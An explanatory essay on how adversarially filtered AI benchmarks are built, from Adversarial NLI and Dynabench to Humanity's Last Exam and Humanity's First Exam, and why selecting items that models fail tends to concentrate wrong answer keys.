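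Nie and colleagues expected repeated rounds of writing and retraining to gradually remove artefacts. If a model takes "not" as a sign of contradiction, a worker can fool it with a true sentence that contains "not", and such sentences go into the next model's training data until the trick stops working. This is plausible for artefacts that workers discover, but workers are paid for any error, so once they have found one reliable weakness they have little reason to look for others.

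To guard against a model learning the habits of particular writers, the builders also reserved some workers' items for the test set. They call the difference between scores on these items and on the whole test set negligible, but it appears real in their figures. BERT trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 19.8% on the whole test set and 19.9% on the reserved items. After training on Adversarial NLI as well, it scored 49.3% and 44.2%. RoBERTa's corresponding scores rose from 31.1% and 31.4% to 53.7% and 49.7%. The gap appeared only after the models had trained on the other writers' items, as one would expect if part of what they learned was those writers' style.

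The builders still made many of the decisions. They assigned the label for each hypothesis, set the number of attempts and decided that two checkers were enough to confirm a label. They also chose the passages, which influenced what workers wrote about. Wikipedia passages full of dates, for example, led to many items about dates and ages. In one confirmed item, the hypothesis is that the film *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, because the original came out in 1978 and the remake in 2004. The answer key labels this entailment, which was correct in 2019 but no longer is.

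The best model in the original paper, XLNet, scored 55.1% over the three rounds, where guessing would score 33%. In 2020, GPT-3, which saw only a few examples, did barely better than chance. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that even the largest models it tested did not exceed 70%, and that this benchmark had the clearest room for improvement of the NLI benchmarks it studied.

More recent scores vary widely. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 63.6% for Mistral Large 3, 71.4% for GPT-4o (a model from 2024) and 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The four models were not all scored the same way, and Grok answered only the first 400 items of each task, so small differences mean little. Stronger models exist, so 78% is probably not the best that AI can do on this test in late 2026.

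Grok, the only one of the four that reasons before answering, scored higher on Adversarial NLI than on ordinary MultiNLI items (71.8%). With so few items, chance could explain some of that gap. Still, items chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa need not be especially hard for a model that works very differently.

### One task, three adversaries

Adversarial NLI changed several things between rounds, which makes it hard to tell how a stronger adversary affects a benchmark. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) changed only the model and kept the task and the source of the passages the same. They built three sets of 12,000 reading comprehension questions, known together as AdversarialQA, one against each of three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF (an older type of neural network), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

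A worker read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The program compared the model's answer with the worker's, and the model won if the F1 score was above 40%. If the worker highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the F1 was 80% and the worker had to try again. Requiring an exact match would have counted this as a model error and filled the benchmark with questions where the two answers differed only in where they ended.

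| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Questions that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that passed the check by other people | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test set | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Comparison questions, in a sample of 100 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

Workers earned $2.00 for a task in which they wrote up to five questions that beat the model. At the average completion times, this comes to about $13 an hour for writing against BiDAF and $10 for the harder work of writing against a stronger model, BERT or RoBERTa. Of 1,386 workers who completed the training task, 752 qualified. The builders read samples of their work throughout and removed 99 workers and all their work. The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question.

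For the development and test sets, three other people answered each question, and the question was kept if at least one of them gave the same answer as the writer. This rule is lenient, since the other two could disagree with the writer. Bartolo and colleagues chose it because bad questions are difficult to tell from hard ones as the questions get harder. For the same reason, the falling human scores in the table could mean that the questions got harder, that more of them were faulty, or both.

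In samples of 100 questions from each set, 57% of SQuAD questions had an answer stated almost word for word in the passage, but only 8% of those written against BiDAF did. Questions written against a model more often required paraphrase, outside knowledge or several steps of inference, and the last two became more common as the model got stronger. Fewer of their answers were names, dates or numbers.

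Earlier research had shown that models could do well on reading comprehension by matching words in the question with words in the passage, or by picking any phrase of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. Bartolo and colleagues expected fewer such shortcuts in their data because a question that the model could answer this way would not beat the model. The longest run of words shared by question and passage was indeed shorter, averaging between 2.0 and 2.2 words, compared with 3.0 in SQuAD. However, workers also saw an instruction to avoid words from the passage, which may account for some of the difference. The experiment had no group of workers who got the same instructions without a model.

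The adversary's weaknesses also affected which questions people wrote. The questions written against BiDAF include many more comparisons, such as which of two people was elected earlier. Bartolo and colleagues think BiDAF was worse at these. Its F1 was 8.6 on questions from DROP, another benchmark with many comparisons, while BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. Using only the BERT set would hardly test comparisons.

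Some of the errors were specific to one trained copy of a model rather than to its type. The researchers retrained each adversary on the same data with a different random starting point and tested it on the questions the original had failed. By design, the original had matched none of the answers exactly. The new copies got 11.6% (BiDAF), 18.9% (BERT) and 16.1% (RoBERTa) exactly right. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several adversaries at once, as Nie and colleagues had done in their later rounds.

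The questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, were also the first to become easy. RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD and all three new sets, reached an F1 of 74.1 on them, close to the human score of 78.5. It scored 52.7 on the questions written against RoBERTa itself, where people scored 73.7.

### Dynabench

If every set of this kind goes out of date, one solution is to keep writing new examples. Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a website for this purpose, in September 2020. Visitors or paid workers tried to fool a current model, other people checked the results, and the organisers periodically released the confirmed errors as a new dataset. Once new models could handle most of these errors, people would try to fool those models in the next round. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), Meta AI promised that the process "cannot saturate" and would be less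 prone to artefacts.

The reason it gave is close to that of Nie and colleagues. In one dataset of questions about images, the answer to "how many" is often "2". A model that has learned to answer "2" may do well on a fixed test, but people who can see its answers will quickly find pictures of three or four things. Their examples then go into the training data, and they look for another weakness.

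Dynabench also proposed measuring progress by the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that checkers confirm divided by the number of examples that people write. Unlike a score on a fixed set of past failures, this rate includes the attempts that did not fool the model. But it also depends on who writes the examples. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers did. If so, a change of writers could double a model's error rate without any change in the model.

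The platform started with four tasks, each run differently. The NLI team added a fourth round to Adversarial NLI, and the question-answering team continued from *Beat the AI*. In sentiment analysis, some workers edited a sentence from a real review and others wrote from scratch, and the edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. They asked the analysts to reverse the correct label of about half the later entries by making small changes, partly because there were so few writers.

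Kiela and colleagues addressed several objections to the plan. One was that writers might concentrate so much on a model's latest weakness that new models would lose abilities gained in earlier rounds. They recommended testing on all the rounds, perhaps giving more weight to recent ones, and on good ordinary test sets as well. They answered the complaint that scores on a changing benchmark can't be compared by saying that machine translation researchers already accept a new test set every year. They could not fully explain how a benchmark can be fair to models that do not exist yet, but they hoped that a group of good models with different designs would be a reasonable stand-in.

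They also conceded that costs would probably rise with each round, since a better model takes more attempts to fool. This is the main weakness in the claim that the process cannot saturate, because even if people can always find another error, at some point nobody will want to pay for enough errors to fill a test set.

Dynabench grew quickly at first, though more and more of its activity had little to do with fooling models. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues' *Dynaboard* (2021) added a service that ran submitted models in the cloud and measured their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy. That September, Facebook AI (2021) let anyone set up a task, and reported 400,000 raw examples, eight papers and four large datasets from the first year. In the DADC Workshop's contest on the platform, *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), each team submitted 100 questions meant to fool a model.

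Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its tests of computer hardware. MLCommons reported that the platform had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples, and planned to use it for a wider range of contests, including one on dataset quality. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. The contest used Dynabench only to collect and rank submissions.

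Language models can now also write the items. In *VAULT* (2025), a Llama 4 model writes hypotheses to fool a smaller NLI model, and three other language models check the labels. An item passes only if all three agree. This avoids paying people to write and check items, but if all three checkers make the same mistake, the wrong label ends up in the answer key.

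## Questions screened against frontier models

The adversaries in Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI* were fairly small models trained for a single task, and a crowdworker could often beat them by rewording a sentence or comparing two dates. GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt questions on almost any subject without special training, and its successors can reproduce more facts than any one person knows. To find questions that these models would get wrong, benchmark builders had to look for popular misconceptions or obscure facts, or hire experts.

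Large language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. Benchmark builders therefore had to decide how many models to test, how many attempts to allow and how many wrong answers to require, and their choices differed widely.

### TruthfulQA: one part screened, one part not

For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" A model trained on human writing may repeat the myth that this causes arthritis.

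The authors wrote the questions in two stages. In the first, they tried each question on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. In the second, they used what they had learned to write another 380 that they expected people and models to answer incorrectly, and they did not test these on GPT-3.

Only the first part went through a failure screen, so comparing the two parts gives some idea of what the screen did. The comparison is imperfect because the second part isn't an ordinary sample of questions either. The authors had just learned in the first stage what fooled GPT-3.

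The headline scores combine both parts. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, and a human participant answered 94% truthfully. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The screen could have caused some of this difference for GPT-3, because the authors had removed questions that the largest version got right but had not done the same for the smaller versions.

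Two other results suggest that screening was not the only reason larger models did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percentage points less truthful than one 60 times smaller, although nobody had screened the questions against that family. Larger models also did better, as usual, on ordinary trivia questions made by changing a few words in each original question. The misconceptions that the original questions targeted seem to have caused much of the poor performance, though other researchers later found shortcuts in the multiple-choice version.

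### SimpleQA: one wrong answer out of four

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Paid AI trainers wrote the questions. For each question, the trainer saw four answers from OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to write a new question. Usually all four answers came from versions of GPT-4, but for a small portion of the questions one came from the weaker GPT-3.5.

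A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the builders kept it only if the two agreed.

This screen is fairly mild because a question can pass even if three of the four answers are right. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on the finished set, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 42.7%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, was not used in the screening and scored only 28.9%. This is weak evidence that the questions were no easier for outside models, because Claude declined to answer 35% of them and GPT-4o only 1%. On the questions they attempted, Claude was right about 44% of the time and GPT-4o about 39%. The screen may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, or Claude may have skipped the questions it was least likely to get right, and these scores aren't enough to tell which.

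### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has a much stricter screen. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, invited experts to submit questions that the best models of late 2024 could not answer. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

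Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Questions had to be original, with a short answer that was easy to check but hard to find on the internet. One question was how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Contributors wrote questions in a version of the loop that crowdworkers had used. A contributor entered a question with its answer and a detailed solution, and the program tried the question on several models. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change a question if a model got the right answer by faulty reasoning, for example by adding more answer choices. This removes some lucky guesses, but it also lets contributors keep adjusting a question until the models fail.

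GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, while o1-mini and o1-preview attempted only the text-only ones. A question that required an exact answer passed the screening only if every model that attempted it got it wrong. About three quarters of the questions in the final set require an exact answer.

Phan and colleagues state the rule for multiple-choice questions, which have at least five options, in two ways. In the main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. In the appendix, all but one of them had to fail. The two rules are equivalent for a text-only question with five options. Chance is 20%, so one right answer out of six (17%) is allowed but two (33%) are not. The rules differ for a question with an image, because one right answer out of four is 25%, which is better than chance. That question would pass under the appendix rule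 but not under the rule in the main text.

The numbers shrank at each stage:

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Logged attempts | More than 70,000 |
| Submissions that stumped the models | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | About 6,000 |
| Final public set | 2,500 |

About one in five attempts passed the model screening. This rate doesn't measure the models' accuracy on ordinary expert questions, because contributors were trying to beat the models and could revise a question and try again.

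People with graduate degrees then reviewed the submissions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, and reviewers helped the contributor clarify it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose from the questions rated good or outstanding. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, so some errors in the answer key got through.

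In January 2025, Phan and colleagues described the set as having 3,000 questions. After its release, they offered rewards for finding errors and ran models with web search on the questions. If a model got a question right only with search, they removed the question if its answer was easy to find online. They replaced some of the deleted questions from a reserve and fixed the public set at 2,500 in April 2025, with little change in model scores.

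The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether models have been trained too closely on the public one. They plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach the highest score possible given the errors in the original. Dynabench had a similar aim, but HLE's question writers are much harder to replace than crowdworkers.

### From 3% to more than 50%

The first models tested on HLE scored very low, including several that had not been used to screen the questions. The January 2026 version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, adds scores for models released later.

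| Period | Model | Accuracy | Used in the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| | Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| | o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | No |
| | o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | No |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | No |
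| | GPT-5 | 25.3% | No |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% | No |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 46% | No |
| | Claude Fable 5 | About 53% | No |

The January 2026 figure comes from the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). The mid-2026 figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as reported in systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. Different testers may get somewhat different results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since, so 53% is probably not the best score today.

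Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the launch scores were low partly by design. The four screening models scored slightly above the near-zero result one might expect, because their answers vary between attempts and the rule for multiple-choice questions allowed for a lucky guess. The grader also changed from GPT-4o during submission to o3-mini in the final evaluation, and the two may have disagreed about some borderline answers.

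Guessing alone could account for the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on HLE. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, and someone who guessed among five options would get a fifth of them right, or 4.8% of the whole exam. All three models scored less than that. Phan and colleagues rightly warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Scores from models that weren't used to screen the questions are more informative. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, although no one had selected questions because it failed them. Some of the selection effect probably carried over to it, as with BERT in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, but a score that low suggests the questions really were hard for models of that generation. o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, did much better on the text-only questions, though it still got most of them wrong.

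The later rise is far too large to be noise. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and models passed it about half a year after that.

According to the University of Sydney article, the rise means only that models have become better at the kinds of questions in the exam, which developers now have a reason to optimize for, not that they are approaching human intelligence. The questions and answers have been public since early 2025, so models could also have seen them in training. Scores on the private set would help test this, but as of August 2025 the organisers had not published any. Still, a rise from 3% to 53% on difficult questions is hard to explain without a large gain in knowledge and reasoning, especially since models have made similar gains on other hard tests.

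### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that screens for easy questions that models get wrong, rather than hard ones. The paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), argues that most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do and miss how often it fails at simple ones. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order. Another shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

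When a new model is released, people often post its silliest mistakes on X and Reddit. The builders began by collecting widely shared posts of this kind and sorting them into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They left out image generation because it is hard to grade objectively. They then assembled a trial set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams, and used it to identify 23 narrower skills.

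For each skill, they wrote new questions, called seeds, so that models could not have seen them before. A seed had to test only one skill. It also had to produce at least one error when five models each tried it four times. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two Claude models from Anthropic (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Gemini 3.1 models from Google (Pro and Flash-Lite), and the screening took place in May and June 2026. Finally, reviewers had to give the seed all three of these tags:

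- **Simplicity:** the task and the mistake are easy to explain.
- **Relatability:** people can solve it with common sense or by looking, without special knowledge.
- **Shock Value:** it seems absurd that such a capable model would get it wrong.

The builders found 321 seeds that met all the requirements. The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the 23 skills. Each family has a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Four people also tried the seeds, and every seed in the final exam had correct answers from at least three of them.

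Only 112 prompts are public. The other 432 are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

### Right once or right every time

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On single attempts, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When a model needed to succeed only once in four attempts, all five scored 100% on the families.

The main score is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%. Outside the top five, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

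Some of this drop is expected, because 16 right answers in a row are harder to get than one. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors had fallen at random across the exam, it would have given 16 right answers in a row for only about 70% of the families (0.978 to the 16th power). It did so for 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families, where it fails repeatedly or gives different answers each time.

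Those weak spots are mostly visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. Errors about position, direction or the path of a line make up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects another 23%. More time to reason helped much less with visual errors than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include images. Visual errors are therefore more common than the 58% share of prompts with images would alone suggest.

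It is less clear how these results compare with human reliability. The people who checked the seeds were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, below the best models' scores on the whole exam. If their errors were random, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Human errors are probably not random either, so the real figure could be much higher. But 85.8% can't be called low by human standards until people have taken the same test of 16 answers.

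### How strict the four screens are

The table compares how likely a question is to pass each screen if every model has the same chance of answering it correctly, each attempt is independent, and the models always give an answer.

| Benchmark | Models and attempts | Rule for admission | Chance of passing if models are right half the time | Chance of passing if models are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
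| TruthfulQA, first part | GPT-3 | Authors dropped most questions it got right | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |
| TruthfulQA, second part | None | No screen | 100% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | Four answers, mostly from GPT-4 versions | At least one wrong | 94% | 34% |
| HLE, exact answer, text only | Six models, one answer each | All wrong | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| HLE, five options, text only | Six models, one answer each | At most one right | 11% | 0.006% |
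| Humanity's First Exam, seeds | Five models, four answers each | At least one wrong | Over 99.9% | 88% |

In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes. This makes it more likely that all six models fail an HLE question, and less likely that at least one of 20 answers to a First Exam seed is wrong. The order of the screens would probably stay the same, but the real differences are smaller than those in the table.

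HLE's screen is by far the strictest, and it pushed the scores of the models used in it close to zero. In Humanity's First Exam, testing more models made the screen looser, because a single error by any of them admitted a seed. An error by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the five, could admit a question that the other four always got right.

The First Exam's screen is stricter than it looks because it selects for the same failure that the main score measures. A seed gets in if at least one of five models answers it correctly fewer than four times out of four, and a model loses credit for a family by the same standard. The exam therefore excludes elementary questions that all five models always got right, which may be the great majority. The top-ranked models are newer than the five in the screen, so their scores are not low by design in the way that HLE's launch scores were. But they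 come from the same three companies and may have inherited some of the same weaknesses.

The Shock Value tag and the viral posts narrow the selection further, toward mistakes that people find funny or embarrassing. A dull mistake, such as misreading a date on an invoice, may matter more to users but is less likely to spread on social media. The 85.8% therefore measures the best models' reliability on simple questions of a kind known to cause errors. Estimating their reliability on everyday questions would require choosing the questions without looking at which ones models fail.

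Google is running a public contest until December 15, 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $50,000 worth of prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Rojas notes that the prizes are merchandise and that the winning entries may help shape future versions of the exam.

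## Why selecting on failure collects wrong answer keys

A model loses credit when it can't solve an item, but also when it solves the item and the answer key is wrong. A failure screen treats both cases the same, so it drops most of the sound items that a good model can solve and keeps most of the ones with wrong keys.

### A worked example

Suppose a builder has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and keeps only those where the adversary model's answer differs from the key. The model solves 90% of the 950 sound items, so 95 of those remain. It matches the wrong key on only 5% of the other 50, so on average 47.5 of those remain. The share of items with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% of the original pool to about a third of the test.

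The builder then adds a second model. It solves half of the remaining sound items, which are harder than average because the first model failed them all. It also matches 5% of the remaining wrong keys.

| | Sound items | Items with wrong keys | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| First model fails | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| Both models fail | 47.5 | 45.1 | 49% |

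Someone who knew every correct answer would score about 67% on the test screened with one model and 51% on the test screened with both, and would look overconfident on each.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of wrong keys in the pool, and θ is their share among the items that survive. The fraction of items with wrong keys that survive is c, and the fraction of all items that survive is f. With one model, θ = πc/f = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.1425, or a third. The share of wrong keys rises whenever items with wrong keys survive more often than items in general (c > f).

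The problem gets worse as models improve. With the same pool, 9% of the survivors would have wrong keys if the first model solved only half of the sound items, but 83% would if it solved 99% of them.

The effect is smaller when models fail the same items, which they often do. If a second model fails every sound item the first one failed, it removes none of them, and the share of wrong keys stays at about a third. The effect is also smaller when models make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. If the first model matched 40% of the wrong keys instead of 5%, only 30 of them would survive, and they would make up 24% of the test.

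Since c can't be more than 1, θ can't be more than π/f. For Humanity's Last Exam, f was about 0.19, so if 2% of the logged attempts had wrong keys, at most about 11% of those that passed the screen did. This bound is rough because contributors could retry, but auditors have found many errors in the exam.

### Wrong labels in ImageNet

Measuring θ directly requires a large pool of items whose keys other people have already checked. Guo used ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes, because two teams have relabeled all 50,000 of its validation images. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet, whose annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. A label is wrong if none of those objects belongs to its class, and 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

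Guo ran 103 published image classifiers on these images. ResNet-50, an older network, apparently misclassified about a quarter of them, and 28% of that quarter had wrong labels. Selecting only the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong left 1,892, and 61% of those with a clear annotation had wrong labels. Under the other relabeling, ReaL, the share with wrong labels rose from 15.7% of all images to 69% of the selected ones. The two relabelings differ on 14% of the images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both show a steep rise.

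These figures imply that about 21% of the mislabeled images remained after screening by all 66 classifiers, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones. This gap appeared even though the classifiers matched wrong labels much more often than the model in the worked example did. ResNet-50 alone matched about 41% of the wrong labels, perhaps because it had learned from training labels with similar mistakes.

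Only 11% of the surviving images were correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which is what a benchmark builder would want. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier could fail by naming a different one.

### How well a curve predicts the errors

The share of wrong labels depended mostly on how many images survived. It mattered less whether Guo had made the screen stricter by adding classifiers or by giving each classifier more attempts at different crops of the image. A single curve fitted 462 such screens with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

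θ ≈ 1.3 × π × f^(−0.47)

Each time the share of surviving images halves, the share of wrong labels among them grows by a factor of about 1.4. When a quarter of the images survive, the curve gives 28% wrong labels, which matches the result for ResNet-50. For the 3.8% that survived all 66 classifiers, it gives 67%, somewhat more than the 61% Guo measured.

For the main test, Guo used a version of the curve with separate constants for each way of making a screen stricter. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.4 points on screens built from 22 classifiers not used in the fit, and by the same amount on screens built from 14 others. Assuming that screening leaves the error rate unchanged, or that every wrong label survives, gave errors of at least 29 points. But these tests used new classifiers on the same images, and the curve was less accurate elsewhere. The table shows its predictions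 for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images, and for the selection rules of three published benchmarks, which Guo reran on ImageNet's images.

| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 classifiers fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

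The curve was also too low for CIFAR-10, an image set with only 0.8% of its labels wrong. One of the strictest screens kept 13 images, 7 of them mislabeled. The best classifier in that test misclassified less than 1% of the images, so hardly any correctly labeled ones remained among those it got wrong. The worked example shows the same pattern when the model solves 99% of the sound items.

### Two benchmarks that were cleaner than expected

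The curve greatly overestimated the label errors under ImageNet-A's rule, which let ResNet-50 choose from only 200 of the 1,000 classes. When Guo allowed all 1,000, three times as many images survived (6.9%), but the share with wrong labels was about the same (28%). The restriction to 200 classes had prevented mistakes on correctly labeled and mislabeled images alike. In the formula, it reduced f by about two-thirds and c by slightly more, so θ changed little. Multiple-choice questions also limit the possible answers, so their screens may look stricter than they are for the same reason.

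Still, 24% is nearly four times the 6.5% label error rate in those 200 classes before screening. The published ImageNet-A seems much cleaner. An annotator who saw no model outputs checked 200 of its images and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to judge. This is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, and Guo concludes that ImageNet-A has no measurable excess of errors.

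That conclusion rests on a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 16%, and the annotator missed 4 of 14 known errors in a separate check, so the true rate could be two or three times 6.5%. But ImageNet-A's builders also had people pick out clear pictures of single objects after the screen. Guo's rerun left this step out, which probably explains part of the gap between 24% and 10%.

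The second case is VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the key. Guo counted a key as disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. One question asks why an animal's stripe looks the way it does, and the key is "photoshop", which only one person answered. Others wrote "heredity", "hybrid" and "birth defect". About 19% of all the questions had disputed keys, compared with 66% of the questions that six models all failed. A disputed key is not always wrong, but a model that gives a different answer may be just as correct.

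Guo found fewer disputes in AdVQA than in VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%), despite expecting more because people wrote AdVQA's questions to fool a model of this kind. AdVQA's builders had shown each question to two more people, with a third to break ties, and kept it only if at least two thought it could be answered from the picture. Guo suggests that this check removed the ambiguous questions, though the explanation came after the result. AdVQA also has different pictures and writers from VQA v2, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

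### From images to text

The formula applies to any kind of item, but the numbers in the curve do not carry over, because they come from one set of images and were wrong for others. Guo mentions a companion study of answer keys in text benchmarks, but it had not appeared by early December 2026. Guo notes that adversarial filtering of text tends to keep items on which annotators agree less. Wrong keys, ambiguous questions or harder questions could explain the lower agreement.

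The closest parallel in text is *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve disagreed with the answer key on the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. One of these questions asks whether the Barthel index is adequate on its own for judging how stroke patients fare. All twelve models answered "no", but the key is "yes".

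A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked the keys. It classified 65 of the 107 (61%) as wrong, outdated or ambiguous, compared with 60 of the 445 (13%) for questions on which the four best models disagreed. This difference would be expected if questions that every model fails are more likely to have bad keys. But no doctor reviewed the disputed questions, and a model may agree with other models because it makes the same mistakes.

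In a smaller check, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and reviewed every question that at most one model got right. It found only two wrong keys. The other reviewed questions were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see. Questions of the last kind can have a correct key and still be impossible to answer, and a failure screen will keep those too.

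Model failure is a good enough sign of a bad item that researchers use it to clean benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked parts of fifteen older benchmarks by inspecting every item that at least one of several models got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, bad items accounted for more than half of the models' failures. One bad item states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags a person has, but the answer key is 2. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for items with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across models, and up to 84% of the items they flagged had problems. A builder who selects strictly for items that models fail therefore keeps many of the items that these researchers would inspect for errors.

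Some failures are still model errors. Vendrow and colleagues also found a sound question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, after which "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested, including o3-mini, were wrong about whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

### What human review can undo

In the worked example, about 93 items survive both models, and 45 of them have wrong keys. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong keys and keep all the sound items, 16% of the remaining items still have wrong keys, compared with 5% in the original pool. To get back to 5%, reviewers would have to catch about 94%. Checking all 1,000 items before the screen, with the same 80% success, would also leave 16% wrong but take more than ten times the work. Checking them all first could still be worthwhile if the survivors are harder to check than the rest, which may well be the case when experts write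 the questions.

Careful review can miss many flawed problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests as the answer key. Three experts reviewed each problem before its release. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. Even if all the other problems were sound, 16% of the whole set would be flawed.

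ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 images with doubtful labels, but Guo found that 32% of the images they had taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo accepted only the classes that annotators had found in each image, and left out images with none, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for answers that the old labels had counted as wrong, but lost credit for others that had matched a wrong label.

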